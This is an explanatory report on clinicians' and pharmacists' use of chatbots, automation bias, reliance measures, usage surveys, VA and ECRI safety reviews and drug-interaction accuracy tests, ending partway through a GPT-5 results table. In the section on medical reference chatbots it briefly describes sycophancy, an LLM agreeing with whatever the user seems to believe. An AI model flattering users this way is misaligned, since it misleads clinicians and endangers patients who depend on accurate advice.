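# General-purpose chatbots in clinical and pharmacy work, and automation bias in medicine

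## General-purpose chatbots in clinical work and the meaning of automation bias

General-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, are conversational programs that their makers sell for any task. Each runs on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and produces its answer word by word. Doctors, pharmacists, nurses and other health workers use them to suggest diagnoses, check whether medicines interact and translate for patients, often without their employer's approval. The main safety worry is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself, even when contrary evidence is at hand. Psychologists described it in pilots long before chatbots existed, and researchers have since found it among users of prescribing software, ECG machines and automated drug cabinets.

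An invented case shows how the three tasks can arise together. At eleven at night, a junior doctor is discharging a 78-year-old woman after treatment for pneumonia. She is on eleven medicines, which make 55 possible pairs. They include clarithromycin, an antibiotic she started in hospital, and simvastatin, a cholesterol tablet she has taken for years. Her thighs have ached since yesterday. The ward pharmacist has gone home, and the family speaks Somali. The doctor opens a chatbot on his own phone and asks it to suggest causes of the muscle pain, check the medicines for interactions, and translate the discharge instructions into Somali. Clarithromycin slows the breakdown of simvastatin, and the two together can cause serious muscle damage, so his first two requests have the same answer. He can check that answer in a drug reference, but he can't check the translation because he doesn't read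 Somali.

### Three kinds of tool

A general-purpose chatbot on a doctor's phone has only the patient information the doctor types in. If the doctor leaves out the patient's kidney function, the answer doesn't account for it. The chatbot may cite nothing or link to pages from a web search, and its maker has not validated it for a particular medical use. According to Ruprecht's April 2026 CNN report, *5 ways your doctor may be using AI chatbots*, OpenAI's usage policies bar people from using its services for "tailored advice" without consulting a licensed health professional. Outside researchers do most of the medical testing, after the chatbot is released.

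A medical reference chatbot, such as OpenEvidence, is an LLM product for clinicians that searches the medical literature and links to the papers and guidelines behind its answers. It, too, usually relies on the clinician to type in information about the patient. Ida Sim, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, told Ruprecht that such products are more likely to ground their answers in peer-reviewed research and less prone to sycophancy, an LLM's tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. This is her expert opinion rather than a test result. Carolyn Kaufman of Stanford Medicine, another doctor in the same report, said that when she asks colleagues for a second opinion, they "almost never agree" with the chatbot.

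Clinical decision support is software, often part of the patient record itself, that gives advice about a particular patient. The familiar form is the alert that appears when a doctor prescribes a drug that clashes with another on the patient's list. Here the software receives the patient's medicines, allergies and test results without anyone retyping them, and the warning typically comes from a drug database that specialists maintain. Researchers have studied such systems for decades. The alerts are sometimes inaccurate, which is the starting point of *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017). They also depend on what is in the record, so if the woman's family brought her simvastatin from home and nobody entered it, no alert about it will appear.

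Doctors use these types of chatbot both with and without their employers' approval. Ruprecht reports that some health systems provide their own chatbots, while many doctors use unauthorized ones, including medical products. Ruprecht also reports that some of these medical products advertise compliance with American privacy law in terms that have led doctors to upload patient information.

### How an LLM produces an answer

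An LLM first splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Jonathan Chen of Stanford Medicine complained to Ruprecht that the same question asked ten times can produce ten different answers, and this randomness is one reason. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model until it predicts large amounts of text well, then adjust it further towards answers that people rate highly. Many recent systems also write out intermediate steps before the final answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits this technique with particularly large gains on complex reasoning tasks.

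Wrong answers read as fluently as right ones because the same calculation produces both. The basic loop does not check the finished sentence against the facts. Many texts describe the interaction between clarithromycin and simvastatin, so the true statement is also a likely one, and a current chatbot will very probably get it right. The training material gives much less support for answers about a rare combination, or a dose adjustment that few texts discuss, but the grammar and tone of those answers stay the same. A fluent statement by an LLM that is false or has no source is called a hallucination. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that assertive phrasing, neat structure and citations all signal expertise, so readers come to treat polish as evidence of reliability.

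A doctor can't predict much about a chatbot's next answer from one impressive answer. Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of general-purpose AI as "jagged" because leading systems answer expert-level science questions but still fail at some tasks that look simpler, such as counting the objects in an image or recovering from a basic error in a long piece of work. A good answer about a rare disease is fair evidence that a human colleague is competent in easier matters, but it is weaker evidence when it comes from a chatbot.

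With retrieval, the system searches a collection of documents, gives the model the passages it finds along with the question, and has the model write its answer from them, usually with links. The answer can then draw on guidelines published after the model's training ended, and the reader can open the sources. However, the search may miss the relevant paper, and because the model still generates its answer token by token, it may misstate a paper or cite a real one for a claim that the paper does not support. Retrieval from the literature also adds no information about the patient. If a doctor asks about clarithromycin but forgets to mention that the patient takes simvastatin, a well-sourced answer may still fail to warn of the interaction between the two drugs.

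### Automation bias, from the cockpit to the ward

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, in research on aviation. Mosier and colleagues defined it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. Later authors repeat this definition, and *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, gives it in full. The definition also names two kinds of mistake, errors of commission, in which people act on wrong automated advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

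*Check the box!*, a paper on personnel selection, reviews the flight-simulator studies and reports that crews were as prone to automation bias as people who decided alone. Participants did better when experimenters had told them about the bias and encouraged them to verify the system. Holding people accountable for their accuracy also helped.

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey discussed automation bias together with the related problem of automation complacency, which means monitoring a system less often or less carefully because one thinks it unlikely to err. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists the conditions under which people using imperfect decision support are least likely to catch its errors: the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once, and they are at the end of a shift. At least the last two apply to the doctor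 with the eleven medicines.

*Automation bias*, a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011; in print January 2012), established the term in medicine. They retrieved 13,821 papers from many fields and kept 74. They observed that most research on clinical decision support showed better overall performance but often overlooked the new errors that the software introduced. They linked the bias to trust in the system, to a person's confidence and experience with the task, and to workload, complexity and time pressure. Their list of possible remedies included training, emphasizing the user's accountability, changing the position of advice on the screen, and giving information instead of a recommendation. However, Lyell and colleagues later varied complexity and interruptions in their experiment and found no effect of either on the bias.

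The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American body that studies medication errors, describes a real error of commission in *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*. An elderly patient with new seizures had an order for 300 mg of Dilantin, a brand of the anti-seizure drug phenytoin. A pharmacy staff member typed "dil" into the pharmacy computer, was interrupted, and on returning selected diltiazem, a heart and blood-pressure drug, from the list. The handwritten entry in the ward's medication record was correct, and a nurse had checked it against the original order. The nurse who went to fetch the dose noticed that the record did not match the dispensing cabinet's screen, and followed the screen. By morning the patient had significantly low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

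ISMP also counts the pharmacy entry as automation bias, though it looks more like a mistake in picking from a list than deference to a machine. The nurse's decision is a clear example because she had the correct information in front of her. The wrong drug name came from a person's typing error but looked authoritative on the screen. A chatbot's answer about a mistyped medicine list can make an error look authoritative in the same way.

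An experiment by Lyell and colleagues produced both kinds of error. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine written cases in a simulated prescribing system. Each case contained one medicine that was plainly unsafe for that patient. In a third of the cases the system gave no alerts, in a third it correctly flagged the unsafe drug, and in a third it missed the unsafe drug and flagged a safe one. The students knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong, had been told to double-check them, and could open a standard drug reference from the same screens.

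| Alerts in the prescribing system | Unsafe medicine missed (omission) | Safe medicine dropped (commission) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The correct alerts helped a great deal, which is part of the difficulty, because people stop checking software that prevents most errors. The size of the harmful effect calls for some caution. The participants were students, who missed half of the unsafe drugs without any help, and the software failed in one case out of three, which no working system does. Each missing alert also came with a false alert, so some students may have stopped looking because they believed they had already found the problem.

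The reasons people defer to automated advice are less settled than the fact that they do. Alberdi (2009) objected to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a single cause and so favours training and new procedures, which do not address every mechanism behind the behaviour. Lyell and colleagues cite human-factors research that supports this objection. Some people follow wrong advice because they never open the information that would refute it, while others open all of it and still follow the advice. A rule that tells clinicians to check the source will therefore help those who skip the check more than those who check and still miss the error.

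### Measuring reliance

Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) use both terms to describe behaviour without specifying its cause. They also distinguish reliance from trust. For example, a customer may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is best.

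To measure reliance, Schemmer and colleagues have the person answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. They set aside the cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell there whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) applies the same restriction. The remaining cases give two ratios, each between 0 and 1:

**Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = cases in which the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched to the AI's answer ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right

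**Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = cases in which the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong

A low RAIR means under-reliance and a low RSR means over-reliance. Suppose a pharmacist judges 100 pairs of medicines as safe or unsafe, then sees a chatbot's verdict on each. Both are right on 60 pairs and both are wrong on 6. Only the chatbot is right on 24, and only the pharmacist is right on 10. Alone, the pharmacist scores 70 and the chatbot 84. The final score depends on which verdict the pharmacist accepts in each of the 34 disagreements, shown here for a sceptical pharmacist and a trusting one.

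| | Sceptical pharmacist | Trusting pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 6 ÷ 24 = 0.25 | 20 ÷ 24 = 0.83 |
| RSR | 9 ÷ 10 = 0.90 | 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40 |
| Correct final answers | 60 + 6 + 9 = 75 | 60 + 20 + 4 = 84 |
| Right answers reversed | 1 | 6 |

The trusting pharmacist is nine points more accurate on average but abandons six times as many correct answers. In general, advice changes the number of correct answers by RAIR × (cases where only the AI was right) minus (1 − RSR) × (cases where only the person was right). Average accuracy rises whenever the first product is larger than the second, even if RSR falls.

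The average also gives every mistake the same weight. If the pharmacist's 24 errors were needless warnings about harmless pairs, and the chatbot's 10 were dangerous pairs that it passed as safe, then the trusting pharmacist has avoided 20 needless warnings but let through six dangerous prescriptions. A study that reported only the rise from 70 to 84 would hide this. It would also matter whether the study reported the six reversals as a share of all 100 judgements or of the ten in which the pharmacist's own knowledge was the only protection, since the rate is 6% in the first case and 60% in the second.

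The pattern also occurs outside invented examples. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an image-analysis AI. The experts performed better overall with the AI, but its wrong advice led them to overturn previously correct assessments at a rate of about 7%.

Schemmer and colleagues accept that the pharmacist should follow the higher-scoring chatbot every time if errors are random and nobody could detect them. Where errors have a pattern, or where other evidence exists, a person who judges case by case can beat both the unaided human and the AI. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if that happens. The trusting pharmacist's score of 84 equals the chatbot's, while perfectly distinguishing the chatbot's correct answers from its wrong ones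 would have given 94. In medicine, other evidence is often available in the record, a drug reference or the patient's own account.

The measures have limits in clinical use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that few studies have examined their validity across different fields. They also require the user to form an answer before consulting the AI, and a tired doctor who goes straight to the chatbot never does. He could not have formed one for the Somali instructions because he doesn't read Somali, so his RSR is undefined. Someone else who reads the language would have to catch any error.

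### The age of the models in the studies

Most published studies test models one or more generations older than those in use, because recruitment, analysis and peer review take longer than the interval between releases. Sánchez last updated the literature search for *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) in August 2026, but the one randomized trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning that he selected had given physicians GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. A figure for how often an old model missed an interaction or invented a reference is a poor guide to its successors' error rates, and will often be too pessimistic.

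Findings about human checking last longer because they concern people. The nurse at the dispensing cabinet and the students with their alerts weren't using an LLM, but they made the errors that Mosier and Skitka had described in pilots. A more accurate chatbot can still reduce the number of errors caused by overreliance. If a newer chatbot were wrong on only two of the pharmacist's correct answers instead of ten, a pharmacist who always followed it would have an RSR of zero but would reverse only two right answers, compared with the six that the trusting pharmacist reversed.

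## Surveys and incident reports: how widely chatbots are used and what has gone wrong

In January 2026, 52% of the British general practitioners (GPs) who answered a survey said they had used generative AI in their clinical work. Generative AI includes chatbots and other systems that produce new text, images or other media. Charlotte Blease of Uppsala University and her colleagues survey about 1,000 GPs every year through Doctors.net.uk, a professional network that checks its members' credentials. They ask whether the GPs have purposely used such a tool to assist with any aspect of clinical practice. In February 2024, 20% said yes. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) reports 25% for January 2025. *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease,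 Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports the 52% figure, but its text gives the rise from the previous year as 24 points, although 25% to 52% is 27.

A GP who once had ChatGPT tidy up a letter counts as a user, and so does one who asks it for diagnoses every day. The breakdown by tool and task is therefore more useful than the total. Blease and colleagues give it as shares of the users. As shares of all the GPs who answered, the figures look like this:

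| | January 2025 (1,005 GPs) | January 2026 (1,004 GPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Any generative AI | 249 (25%) | 522 (52%) |
| ChatGPT | 176 (18%) | 351 (35%) |
| Microsoft Copilot | 41 (4%) | 124 (12%) |
| Heidi Health | 44 (4%) | 242 (24%) |
| Notes after the appointment | 87 (9%) | 159 (16%) |
| Referrals | 59 (6%) | 161 (16%) |
| Differential diagnosis | 67 (7%) | 145 (14%) |
| Treatment options | 61 (6%) | 139 (14%) |

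Heidi Health is a scribe, a program that listens to the consultation and drafts the note. GPs use scribes to save typing, not to get medical advice. Scribes account for a good part of the growth, though the questionnaire may have exaggerated it, because GPs had to write in Heidi's name under "other" in 2025, while Heidi has its own row in the 2026 results. The rows cannot be added up because many GPs use more than one tool, but the ChatGPT row alone shows that at least 35% of the 2026 respondents had used a general-purpose chatbot.

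A differential diagnosis is a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. The proportion of users who asked for one hardly changed between the surveys, at 27% and 28%. But the number of users doubled, so the proportion of all GPs who asked for one rose from about one in fifteen to one in seven. The published tables do not link tools to tasks, so it is unclear how many of those GPs used ChatGPT for this and how many used another tool.

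Locums, the temporary doctors who fill gaps in a practice's rota, used the tools differently from the partners who run the practices. Among users, 47% of locums had asked for a differential diagnosis, compared with 21% of partners, while partners were more likely to have used AI for letters. Only 66 locums were users, and Blease and colleagues could not adjust for age or any other factor because the platform gave them totals instead of individual answers. If the difference is real, it matters for automation bias because locums often have no history with the patient and may not know which colleague to ask, so they have less to check a confident answer against.

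The survey has no conventional response rate. In 2026, 9,392 GPs logged in to the site while the invitation was showing, 1,116 opened the questionnaire and 1,004 finished it. Respondents each received a £7.50 shopping voucher, and the survey closed once it had enough answers. Women made up 50% of the sample but 58% of registered GPs. Correcting for that alone would barely change the overall figure, since 49% of women and 56% of men reported use. GPs who spend time online or have strong views about AI may have been more likely to answer, and there is no way to correct for that. However, recruitment was much the same each year, so the increase in reported use is more reliable than the figure for any one year.

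*Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*, an analysis by the Royal College of General Practitioners and the Nuffield Trust, a health research charity, reports a separate 2025 poll of more than 2,100 GPs. Of the respondents, 13% used AI tools their practice provided, 11% used tools they had obtained themselves, such as ChatGPT, and 4% used both kinds. The total of 28% is close to the 25% that Blease and colleagues found in January 2025. More than half of the users (15 of the 28 percentage points) had obtained at least one tool themselves.

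### American doctors and the 81% figure

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest professional body for doctors in the United States, surveyed 1,692 physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) lists 81% as "reporting any awareness or use of AI", but the executive summary says that over 80% "currently use AI". The survey asked which of 17 listed uses of AI, if any, physicians currently incorporated into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered this question, 72% picked at least one. The 81% also includes 9% who were unsure what AI their practice offered. The figure to compare with earlier years is 72%, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023.

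| Use of AI in practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

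Two of the three tasks in the case of the junior doctor discharging a patient at night are at the bottom of this table. The published results don't include the third, checking medicines for interactions. The fastest-growing use, summarizing research, is what medical reference chatbots such as OpenEvidence do, but the AMA did not ask which products doctors used. "Help with diagnosis" could mean ChatGPT or a program that reads X-rays, and "translation" could mean a chatbot or a dedicated translation service. A doctor who describes a puzzling patient to a chatbot might tick "summaries of medical research" instead, so the share using chatbots for diagnosis could be higher than 17%.

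The American Medical Association gives no response rate. In 2026 it began counting partly completed questionnaires and lengthened the list of uses from 15 to 17, which made respondents more likely to find one that applied to them. These changes are unlikely to explain a threefold rise in research summaries, but they could explain some of the smaller shifts, such as the rise in translation from 14% to 18%.

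The gap between professional use of chatbots and their use in patient care is clearest in a small specialist survey, *Current practices and perceptions of ChatGPT in gynecologic oncology*. It drew responses between July and September 2025 from 111 professionals who treat gynaecological cancers. Of these, 67% used ChatGPT professionally, mainly to summarize literature, teach and write papers, but only 17% used it in direct clinical work and 7% to communicate with patients. Reading the figure for professional use as clinical use would therefore overstate clinical use about fourfold. The researchers recruited through social media and let respondents pass the survey on, and nine in ten respondents were in Türkiye, so the percentages are weak evidence about the specialty elsewhere. Most respondents also held academic posts, which probably raised the figures for writing and teaching.

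### Pharmacists

There is less evidence on pharmacists. *Assessing Pharmacists' Use and Perception of AI Chatbots in Pharmacy Practice* reports a survey sent to 1,877 pharmacists in Indiana, Illinois and Michigan who supervise students on placements. Of these, 194 (10.3%) responded, and 59 of the respondents (30.4%) had used an AI chatbot.

With so few replies, the 30% could be far from the truth. If none of the 1,683 people who did not reply had ever used a chatbot, the real share would be 3%, and if all of them had, it would be 93%. Neither extreme is likely, but people interested in chatbots are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about them, which suggests that 30% was too high for the group at the time. The answers about tasks are also hard to interpret, because only 59 people said they had used a chatbot, yet the researchers list 90 respondents under summarizing information and 63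 under looking up information about a disease. Some respondents may have been describing what they would use one for.

Many surveys from other countries cover pharmacists' opinions of AI but not whether they use it. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacy practice in the Middle East*, a 2026 review, includes a survey by Kahwaji and colleagues in which 52.9% of respondents had used ChatGPT and 50% used AI in pharmacy practice. The reviewers found no figure for use in two other studies from the same year, by Khaled and colleagues and by Alrohaimi and colleagues. Khaled and colleagues found that 81.2% of their respondents were aware of AI and that 71.6% expected it to reduce medication errors.

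None of these numbers measures how often pharmacists at work ask a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together. The closest category, "obtaining disease state information", covers uses ranging from refreshing one's memory of a condition to checking a dose for a patient at the counter. None of the surveys described here reports results for nurses separately.

### Use without the employer's approval

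Using AI tools at work without the employer's authorization is often called "shadow AI". The most quoted figures on it come from an online survey of 518 people in American hospitals and health systems, which Wolters Kluwer Health commissioned in December 2025. Wolters Kluwer publishes UpToDate, a medical reference work for clinicians, and sells an AI version, UpToDate Expert AI, which competes with unapproved chatbots. Its report on the survey, *Shadow AI*, ends with an invitation to explore UpToDate Expert AI.

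In the survey, 40% of respondents had come across an unapproved AI tool in their organization but had not used it, and a further 17% had used one. Together they make up the 57% in the Fierce Healthcare headline *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*, so most of that group had only encountered a tool. Wolters Kluwer (2026) rounds the 17% up to "nearly 20 percent" in its press release. About one respondent in ten had used an unapproved tool for direct patient care.

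Of the 518 respondents, 262 were administrators. Fierce Healthcare reports that 19% of the administrators and 15% of the clinicians, or about 38 clinicians, admitted to unapproved use. Some of the survey's more striking findings depend on this small group. For instance, the report says that 26% of the clinicians who had used unapproved tools did so out of curiosity, which is about ten people. The questions also covered AI tools of every kind, and clinicians mentioned data analysis, scheduling and patient engagement as their main uses, so the 15% cannot be read as the share who consult ChatGPT about patients.

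Wolters Kluwer, which sponsored the survey, benefits if it shows widespread, risky use, so the counts may be too high. They may also be too low, because people tend to under-report conduct that breaks their employer's rules. The reasons respondents gave are believable whoever paid for the survey. Almost half had wanted to work faster, and a third said that their employer had no approved tool or that the approved one lacked what they needed. Only 9% of clinicians had helped write or review their organization's AI policy, compared with 30% of administrators.

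Wolters Kluwer also cites a survey, covered by the trade publication *Becker's* in December 2025, in which 58% of frontline health-system staff had used a free, generic AI tool for work at least once in the previous month and 39% did so weekly. The 58% figure is more than three times the 17% figure for unauthorized tools, but the two questions differ. An employer may permit a free tool or have no rule about it, and some staff may not think of a tool as "unauthorized" unless someone has told them it is.

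In January 2025, Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,005 British GPs about the previous twelve months. Of these, 85% said that their employer had not encouraged them to use generative AI, but 91% said that their employer had not prohibited it either. Only 35 reported a prohibition, and 95% had received no training in these tools from their employer. Most of this use can accurately be called "unapproved", but the figures don't suggest that GPs were defying their employers.

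GPs who reported a prohibition were more likely to use generative AI than those who did not, a difference that chance would produce less than 2% of the time. GPs whose employers had encouraged them to use it and those who had received training were also more likely to use it. Employers may ban the tools because staff are already using them, and GPs who use them are more likely to notice the rule, so the result does not establish that bans increase use. It does show that some GPs in workplaces that forbid the tools have used them, either before or after the ban.

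Patient privacy is the risk most closely tied to unapproved use. A doctor who types a patient's history into a personal chatbot account gives it to a company that may have no contract with the hospital. In the AMA survey, 71% of physicians were somewhat or very concerned about patient privacy when using AI tools from outside their institution, and 42% when using the institution's own. A large caption in the Wolters Kluwer report puts the average cost of "AI security breaches" in health care at $7.42 million in 2025, but the text beside it gives the same sum as the average for all security breaches in the industry. If the text is correct, the figure covers stolen records and hacked systems in general and does not measure the cost of a doctor pasting a discharge letter into ChatGPT.

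### An inspection of approved chatbots

A health system can approve a chatbot after reviewing privacy but not the accuracy of its answers, as the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) did. VA gives its staff two general-purpose chatbots, its own VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and lets them enter patient information into both. In October 2025, VA's independent inspector general began examining how clinicians at the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs the department's hospitals and clinics, were using them. The inspectors considered their first finding serious enough to publish before the review was finished. It appeared in January 2026 in the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

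The inspectors learned from interviews with leaders that VHA had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. An informal partnership between two small teams was running the work on AI in health care, and those teams had not coordinated with VHA's National Center for Patient Safety when they introduced the chatbots. The inspectors called this a potential risk to patients but did not report any harm. Task & Purpose, a military news site, pointed out that the memorandum contained no specific cases of endangered patients.

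The VA Office of Inspector General published its full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), on 11 June. VA could not tell the inspectors how many clinicians used the chatbots for patient care. A discussion site about VA GPT had 10,997 active users over 90 days, which is a rough sign of interest. The inspectors also reviewed an internal application where staff share prompts, the instructions that people type into a chatbot. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarizing a patient's care and 6 for other purposes. Paperwork was also a more common use than diagnosis in the British and American surveys.

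Errors in paperwork can still harm patients, because the next doctor reads it. The inspectors cite an experiment by Asgari and colleagues, which found a hallucination rate of 1.5% in clinical notes written by an LLM. Of these hallucinations, 44% were major, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The model also omitted 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major. The rate was therefore about 0.7% for major hallucinations and 0.6% for major omissions. These rates are low for a single statement, but a clinician who signs dozens of notes a week would regularly encounter such errors and would have to spot them in text that otherwise reads well. The rates come from a test with one set of prompts, and nobody has measured them for VA's own chatbots.

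VA was piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a visit and drafts the note, and had already classed it as "high-impact" AI under federal rules. These rules require VA to test such products before deployment, monitor their performance, train their users and arrange human oversight. VA had not classed the chatbots as high-impact, although most of the clinical prompts that staff shared did much the same job as the scribe. VA's AI leaders defended this by comparing a chatbot to a search engine and stressing the individual user's responsibility. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chatbot produces new text that can go straight into a patient's record.

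A White House memorandum of April 2025 gave the leaders' position some support. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that hold back innovation, but it also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk. The main disagreement was over whether drafting a medical note counts as high risk. The inspectors also used Copilot Chat in their review, to go through interview transcripts and documents, and then checked its output against the originals.

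To look for evidence of harm, the inspectors searched for any mention of AI in the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, where VHA staff record errors and near misses. They found none, although the system receives about 180,000 submissions a year. However, the system had no category for AI, and VA cannot tell which notes in a patient's record a chatbot helped to write. The patient safety centre's lead on AI explained that a safety manager might file an incident under its outcome, such as a wrong dose, and never learn that a chatbot had played a part.

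Since then VA has brought the patient safety centre into one of its AI committees. The centre plans to add an AI category to the reporting system, teach staff to recognize AI-related events, and ask about AI when it investigates the causes of serious incidents. The head of VHA accepted two of the inspectors' three recommendations and agreed in principle to the third, which was to define the permitted clinical uses.

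### ECRI's hazard list

ECRI, an American non-profit that tests medical equipment and studies patient safety, publishes a yearly list of the ten health technology hazards it considers most significant. It ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first for 2026, ahead of sudden losses of access to electronic records and of substandard or falsified medical products. ECRI says in *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* that chatbots have suggested incorrect diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and invented body parts in answer to medical questions.

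ECRI's most detailed example concerns electrosurgery, in which a surgeon cuts or seals tissue with an electric current. The current leaves the body through a large pad on the patient's skin, called the return electrode. As a test, ECRI staff asked a chatbot whether it would be acceptable to put the pad over the shoulder blade, and the chatbot said yes. Following this advice would have put a patient at risk of burns, but no patient was involved in the test.

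ECRI selects its hazards using incident investigations, reporting databases and its own device tests. It ranks them by expert judgement about what deserves attention, so the first-place ranking of chatbots does not mean that they injured more people than misconnected feeding tubes, which ranked fifth. ECRI also counts use by the public as part of the hazard. It cites an OpenAI figure that 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, but this figure is about the public and does not measure how often doctors or pharmacists do so.

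ECRI also chose to test only widely available chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, according to *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*, an account by the Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts patient-safety agency. It left out ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence, which their makers designed for health questions. The burns example is therefore evidence about general-purpose chatbots, and it is weak evidence because the announcement omits which chatbot gave the answer and how many others got it right.

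### How harm goes missing from the record

The two VA documents and ECRI's announcement describe no patient harmed because a clinician or pharmacist relied on a chatbot. That does not mean there have been no such cases in health care as a whole. The inspectors interviewed leaders, not ward staff, and they could have found such a case in the system they searched only if someone had written "AI" in the description.

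Neither surveys nor incident reports can show how often clinicians' use of chatbots harms patients. Surveys give the share of respondents who use chatbots, but they don't follow patients, and doctors can't report acting on a wrong answer if they never noticed it was wrong. Incident reports record what happened to patients, but they don't count the times clinicians asked a chatbot and nothing went wrong, so nobody can calculate a rate from them.

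The invented figures below show how many steps lie between a wrong answer and an incident report that mentions it.

| Step | Invented rate | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians ask a chatbot about a patient | – | 100,000 |
| The answer is wrong in a way that matters | 2% | 2,000 |
| The clinician acts on it | 50% | 1,000 |
| The patient comes to harm | 5% | 50 |
| Staff notice the harm and report it | 20% | 10 |
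| The report mentions the chatbot | 10% | 1 |

In this example, one report represents 50 harmed patients. If nobody mentions the chatbot, because the form has no box for it or the doctor used a personal phone against the rules, there are still 50 harmed patients but no reports. If instead only one in a thousand of the wrong decisions hurts anyone, one patient is harmed and the expected number of reports is 0.02, which in practice also means none. A search that finds no reports is consistent with both situations, although one has fifty times as many harmed patients as the other.

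The case of the patient on clarithromycin and simvastatin would probably be lost at the steps near the bottom. If the chatbot had failed to mention the interaction and the doctor had sent her home on both medicines, she might have come back a week later with severe muscle damage. Someone could have correctly filed a report under "drug interaction", but it would have contained no sign of the chatbot conversation on the doctor's phone. If the damage had been milder, her family might have blamed the aching on her illness and never called anyone.

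Surveys of use are relevant only to the first row, and they mostly record whether someone has ever used a chatbot, not how many questions they asked. VA's new reporting category would affect the last row. If it works, the number of recorded AI-related incidents will rise from zero in its first year because of better recording, even if care has not changed.

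## Accuracy tests: drug interactions and other medicines questions

Researchers can measure how often a chatbot answers wrongly by asking it questions with known answers. Incident reports can't show this rate. Drug interactions, in which one medicine changes the effect or safety of another, suit such tests because specialist publishers have already graded thousands of them. In the most recent tests, chatbots found most of the serious interactions, but they also raised a great many false alarms in the tests that counted them.

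### How a pharmacist checks an interaction

A pharmacist normally starts with a curated database such as Micromedex or Lexicomp (now called UpToDate Lexidrug). Editors read the trials, case reports and product labels, decide whether two medicines interact, and grade the pair. Lexicomp's grades are A (no known interaction), B (no action needed), C (monitor the patient), D (consider changing the treatment) and X (avoid the combination). The pharmacist enters the patient's list and the software looks up every pair, which is 55 pairs for the 78-year-old woman on eleven medicines.

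The grade describes two drugs in general, so the pharmacist then has to judge what it means for this patient, considering the dose, the length of treatment, the patient's kidney function and the available alternatives. Clarithromycin and simvastatin are an easy case because simvastatin's label rules out the combination. The usual response is to stop simvastatin until the antibiotic course is over. The woman also needs a blood test for muscle damage because her thighs ache. With a grade C pair, the pharmacist may only book a blood test for the following week.

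A chatbot has no table of drug pairs to look up, and the way it generates text doesn't guarantee that it considers all 55 pairs. If the user asks for Lexicomp's grades, the chatbot will generate letter grades without access to the database. However, it can explain how an interaction works and take account of anything else the doctor types in, such as poor kidney function.

### GPT-5 in intensive care

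*Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on the medicine lists of 101 adults in intensive care at a teaching hospital in Bursa, Türkiye. The researchers collected the lists on one day in September 2025, when GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model. The patients took about eight medicines each. For each list, the researchers asked GPT-5 to report only interactions of grade D or X, and they compared its answers with those of the UpToDate Drug Interaction Checker, which uses the same letter grades.

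GPT-5 produced 726 warnings, about seven per patient. UpToDate found about one per patient. The 726 warnings break down as follows:

| UpToDate's grade for the same pair | GPT-5 warnings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction listed | 349 | 48% |
| B (no action needed) | 35 | 5% |
| C (monitor) | 262 | 36% |
| D (consider changing treatment) | 59 | 8% |
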